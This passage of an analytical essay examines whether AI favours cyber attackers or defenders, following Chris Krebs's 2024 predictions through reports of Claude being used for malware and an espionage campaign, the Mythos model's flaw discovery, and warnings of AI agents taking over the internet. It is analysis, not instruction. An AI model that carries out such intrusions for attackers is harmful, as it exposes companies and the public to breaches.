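In May 2024, Krebs discussed a different way to relieve defenders onstage with Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event in San Francisco. Their topic was "secure by design", the principle that software makers should build in security before they sell a product, so that customers have fewer flaws to deal with. Easterly argued that this would help against both ransomware gangs and Chinese state hackers, since both look for vulnerabilities to get in. It could also help an overworked SOC more than a better search tool would, because there would be fewer break-ins to search for.

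During the conference, 68 technology firms signed a voluntary pledge that CISA was promoting, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Krebs said a voluntary sense of responsibility was only one of four "levers" that would move companies, along with civil litigation, regulatory action and legislation. He acknowledged that the EU was "setting the agenda" with laws like its AI Act, SC Media reported.

This differs in emphasis from the advice to NIST three months earlier, but Krebs may not have changed his mind. He was talking about software security in general, and he had already accepted that Congress might legislate on AI. SC Media quotes too little of him for us to tell whether he welcomed the EU's lead. But his reason for wanting several levers presumably applies to AI as well, since other people suffer some of the harm when a company leaks their data through a chatbot, as they do when a company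 sells flawed software.

On AI, Krebs told the audience to expect "waves" of "combat" between attackers and defenders. He thought the defenders would win because of what private companies were building.

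## Who did Krebs think was ahead, and has that judgment held?

At the RSA Conference in May 2024, Krebs predicted that defenders would win. On August 6, he told Black Hat's AI Summit that "the defense is winning" in the contest of "AI versus AI", SiliconANGLE reported. His judgment was probably right in 2024, but it looks much weaker now, mainly because AI has started to find software flaws faster than people repair them.

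Krebs gave two reasons for thinking defenders were ahead. They had some "leading-edge capabilities that are actually working", and state hackers were "still messing around with what works". He didn't name the capabilities or mention criminals. Both reasons describe the summer of 2024, and neither explains why defenders would stay ahead once the hackers had finished experimenting.

It's also unclear how he could know. His colleague Cary warned in a 2024 brief that AI in hacking operations "won't have obvious fingerprints". At Black Hat, Steve Stone, of the data security company Rubrik, said there had probably already been "a really nasty AI intrusion" that nobody knew about. The best evidence for Krebs's view came from companies that could see what hackers typed into their models. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were experimenting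 with LLMs but had found only modest uses for them, according to CyberScoop's *Feds say AI favors defenders over attackers in cyberspace* (2024). (The two companies presumably couldn't see groups that ran other models.)

Officials with no product to sell said much the same that month. Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division thought AI probably offered more benefits than threats, but called this "a precarious balance". Rob Silvers, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security, had seen more "defensive promising uses" than "offensive actual uses". This slightly favors defenders because it compares their promising uses with attackers' actual ones. Silvers added that "the jury's still out" on who would gain in the end.

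Others at Black Hat warned about a separate problem, the security of AI systems themselves. The investor Dave DeWalt estimated that $67 billion had gone into AI over the previous year and only about $300 million into securing it. Researchers from the security company Wiz described breaking into the model repositories of three AI providers. Krebs could be right about AI as a weapon even if companies were careless about protecting their own models.

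### The defenders' data

In the reported remarks, Krebs gave no general reason why AI should favor defenders, but others did. An LLM works the same way for both sides, so its usefulness depends partly on the information the user can give it, and defenders have far more. If an employee's account gains a new device, the company can check that against years of the employee's logins. An intruder who has just arrived doesn't know what normal activity looks like and has to find out without attracting attention.

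Cary made this case in the brief on AI and hacking. Defenders, Cary argued, had always controlled the environment attackers must operate in, but had "long failed to capitalize on this advantage". They could finally use it by having LLMs read a company's central logs, learn what typical behavior looks like and flag departures from it. Cary thought few new technologies had so clearly favored defenders from the start.

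IT Brew's *RSA 2024* (2024) reported that several prominent people agreed around the time of the 2024 RSA Conference. Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia called the data "an asymmetry in favor of the defender" of a kind the industry rarely sees. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, expected whoever had more data to win in the long term. The security technologist Bruce Schneier also thought AI would help defense more in the near term, but said he had "no idea" about the long term. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, declined to bet and recommended "constant watchfulness".

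The first of the argument's two weak points is adoption. Cary wrote that defensive AI "only needs to be adopted", but defenders had already wasted a structural advantage for years, so adoption is harder than "only" suggests. In a survey by Google Cloud and the Cloud Security Alliance, 67% of 2,486 professionals said they had tested AI for security, which is a long way from relying on it. In December 2025, Royal Hansen of Google was still urging defenders to start. In remarks quoted by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, Hansen said that defenders far outnumbered attackers but that "they have to use AI in defense".

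The second is that logs help a company catch an intruder but don't help it much to find flaws in the software it runs. Anyone can download open-source code, so attackers have the same data on it as defenders. Cary accepted that automated discovery would speed up both sides, and that attackers could then exploit firms that were slow to find and fix their own flaws.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, so no argument about data settles by itself who is ahead.

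### If discovery speeds up and repair doesn't

A hypothetical example shows why repair matters so much. Suppose a software maker learns of 100 flaws a month and repairs them all. AI then triples discovery to 300 a month, while repairs stay at 100. The backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year. A flaw that joins the end of the queue then will wait two years. If AI also doubles repairs to 200 a month, the backlog after a year is 1,200 and the wait is six months.

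A sensible company would fix the worst flaws first, so the average wait overstates the danger. A longer list of known flaws also doesn't make the software less safe, because the flaws existed before anyone found them. The risk rises when attackers can find the same flaws before the company fixes them.

If the software has a limited number of flaws, and programmers don't add new ones too quickly, discovery eventually slows and the repair team clears the backlog. The software is then safer than it was before AI. So AI could plausibly favor attackers for a few years and defenders after that, roughly the reverse of what Schneier expected at RSA.

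### From "winning" to "chilling"

Krebs repeated his judgment in an interview that Cyber Daily, an Australian publication, ran on March 31, 2025, a few weeks before he left SentinelOne. He was reluctant to say that defenders were winning overall, since "nobody wins in this game". But he said "the good guys are winning in AI" because they were investing in it, testing it and training people, though he cited no results from those efforts.

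This version of his judgment is easier to check because he was more specific about attackers. He said they used AI for research and automation but "haven't really hit scale" in developing software or malware, or in discovering vulnerabilities. He thought all that "could be down the road".

Attackers were soon using generative AI for malware, at least. Anthropic's study covers the year starting that same month, and about two thirds of the banned accounts in it had used Claude to develop malware. Those accounts aren't a representative sample of all attackers, but they make it hard to argue that this use was still rare.

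In the same interview, Krebs said that better defenses were pushing attackers toward places that companies neglect. Attackers looked for old devices at the edge of the network that might still have a default password, talked help desks into restoring access to accounts, or offered an employee $10,000 for half an hour with a login. Defenders also have the least data in these places. An unmonitored device may send no logs at all, and a bribed employee's login looks like a normal one.

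By August 2025, a year after Krebs's remark, the industry had split into two camps, according to Axios' *Cybersecurity's dual AI reality*. One still believed that defenders had the upper hand because criminals lacked the money and computing power to build good AI tools. The other thought criminals were already building them from open models. They disagreed mainly over how much generative AI would improve in the next year. One of the defenders' new tools, a prototype Microsoft agent for detecting malware, caught only 24% of malicious files.

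By that October, two of the RSA panelists, Schneier and Adkins, had become much more worried. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they and Gadi Evron warned that AI threatened to "tip the scales completely" toward attackers. Companies had long assumed they would have time to install a fix after a flaw became known, but the three thought this was no longer safe.

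Much of their evidence came from people trying to improve security. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. The company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 in a few months to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Such discoveries help defenders if someone fixes the flaws in time.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron also described how repair might catch up, though they called all of it speculation. Software makers could have AI search for flaws and patch them before each release. Later, companies might use AI to patch the software they buy without waiting for the vendor. That would be faster, but a company's own patch could break something, and it isn't clear who would be liable.

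In November 2025, Krebs told CBS News that the espionage campaign carried out with Claude was "pretty chilling" and a sign of what was to come. According to Anthropic, Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Krebs told Axios, for *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), that Claude was "only one model" and attackers were probably abusing the others too. He said security experts had expected such attacks for years.

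He didn't withdraw his verdict in those remarks, and one campaign wouldn't have refuted it. But he had reached it in 2024 partly because state hackers hadn't worked out how to use AI, and some of them now had. Many others had shared his earlier view. Until 2025, professionals generally agreed that AI was improving defense faster than attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, which describes a shift that year.

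### Mythos and the repair gap

The clearest reversal came from Stamos, Krebs's former business partner. At Black Hat in 2024, he called analyst efficiency the best defensive use of generative AI. In March 2026, he said the industry was entering "at least two to three years" that would be "pretty insane", as Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, called it "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two".

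Stamos described a backlog much like the invented one. He said AI companies' models had found thousands of flaws that the companies lacked the capacity to check or patch. He also saw a "collective action problem", which a faster analyst doesn't solve: each new generation of models might find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software that everyone depends on, and nobody was doing the massive rebuilding that might be necessary.

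Stamos said that finding a flaw is easier than writing an exploit that gets past the protections in modern processors, and that he hadn't yet seen AI speed up exploit writing in the same way. He guessed that it might within six months or a year. Mandia had a commercial interest, since his new company, Armadin, builds AI agents that break into networks. But both men put a time limit on their warning, which someone trying to sell products through permanent fear would have no need to do.

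Less than two weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced a preview of a new model, Claude Mythos, according to the SANS Institute. The model found flaws as old as 27 years in widely used open-source code. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes how human experts and millions of automated tests had missed them. (Ben Buchanan, a guest on the podcast, advises Anthropic.) So the many flaws that AI was finding weren't all trivial mistakes that nobody had bothered to look for.

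Anthropic decided against a public release, which gave defenders a head start, though it is unclear whether they could use it. Two weeks after the announcement, Krebs's old agency, CISA, still had no access to the model, though some other government agencies did, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reported that the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said on April 28 that no agency had yet deployed the model and that its performance in real conditions was uncertain.

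Repairs are slowest for some of the most critical systems. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Mythos could help water systems and gas suppliers that have struggled to keep their technology up to date. But Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks pointed out in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that fixing the equipment that runs a cargo ship or a cell tower isn't as simple as updating software.

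The head start was also short if open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months, much less than the two-year wait in the invented example. Publishing a fix can itself help attackers, as the experiment with Firefox's fixes showed.

In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies, presumably the Five Eyes, warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defenses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Although this was a forecast, it was much more pessimistic than the FBI's cautiously optimistic view in 2024.

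*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that defenders need more than a powerful model, because somebody must turn its discoveries into fixes that people can install. Small businesses and open-source maintainers are hard to reach, and many would need help with this. CSIS wanted every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses within months, and the government to help decide which flaws to patch first.

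### Are the old defenses enough?

By September 2026 some officials thought the talk about AI had gone too far. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division told a Washington conference that "what will prevent the attacks in the next 18 months" is what would have prevented yesterday's. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reports that leaders at the conference said simple failures still did the most damage. They recommended familiar measures such as managing accounts properly and using strong multifactor authentication.

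A company with the right controls can often stop an intruder who has exploited an unknown flaw, because the intruder still needs passwords and a way to move around the network. This is a serious objection to the gloomier forecasts. Attackers also hadn't made obvious use of the repair gap. Sanabria saw no increase that month in attacks through previously unknown flaws.

But Bilnoski's point doesn't show that defenders are ahead. Simple attacks could do the most harm whether AI has changed little or has made them easier to carry out. Known controls also protect only the companies that use them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the same conference that AI was exposing long-standing weaknesses more than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). If those weaknesses survived twenty years of advice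 about basic security hygiene, companies seem unlikely to fix them in a few months.

Some critics disputed a different claim. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne objects to the idea that AI will hack everything and then kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive had warned about AI agents taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's NCSC, calls this "not a credible warning" because the chief executive didn't explain how the agents would do it or avoid the police. Even if both critics are right, attackers could still have the advantage over an ordinary company with a long list of unpatched flaws.

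Who is ahead probably depends on the task. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a policy report, argues that the net advantage "is not predetermined" and varies with the tool. The evidence so far suggests that AI has helped defenders most in sorting alerts and searching logs, as Stamos and Cary expected. Faster discovery of flaws seems to favor attackers, at least until repair catches up.

### Krebs in 2026

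Krebs kept talking about AI and security after he left SentinelOne, but he doesn't seem to have returned to the question of who is ahead. He appeared on Barron's Roundtable as the founder of the Krebs Group to discuss growing cyber threats to businesses and governments. Fox wrote the headline, *Former CISA director warns AI is revolutionizing cyber warfare*, so its wording shouldn't be attributed to him.

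On November 20, 2026, Krebs discussed a run of US technology outages in the PBS News interview *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026). Officials said the outages weren't attacks, but concern was growing that AI would bring real ones. PBS's summaries of that interview and the next one don't attribute to Krebs any view on whether offense or defense was ahead.

That was on December 3, for PBS News' *Tech companies issue warning on AI threats to encryption and cybersecurity* (2026). Major technology firms had just urged companies to adopt new encryption standards, hours after the National Security Agency warned that AI might soon make current standards obsolete. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence at that point that AI had broken modern encryption, but still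 advised businesses to switch quickly.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards were unaffected. Those standards already provide a fix, but installing them is slow. Both companies now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had originally planned.
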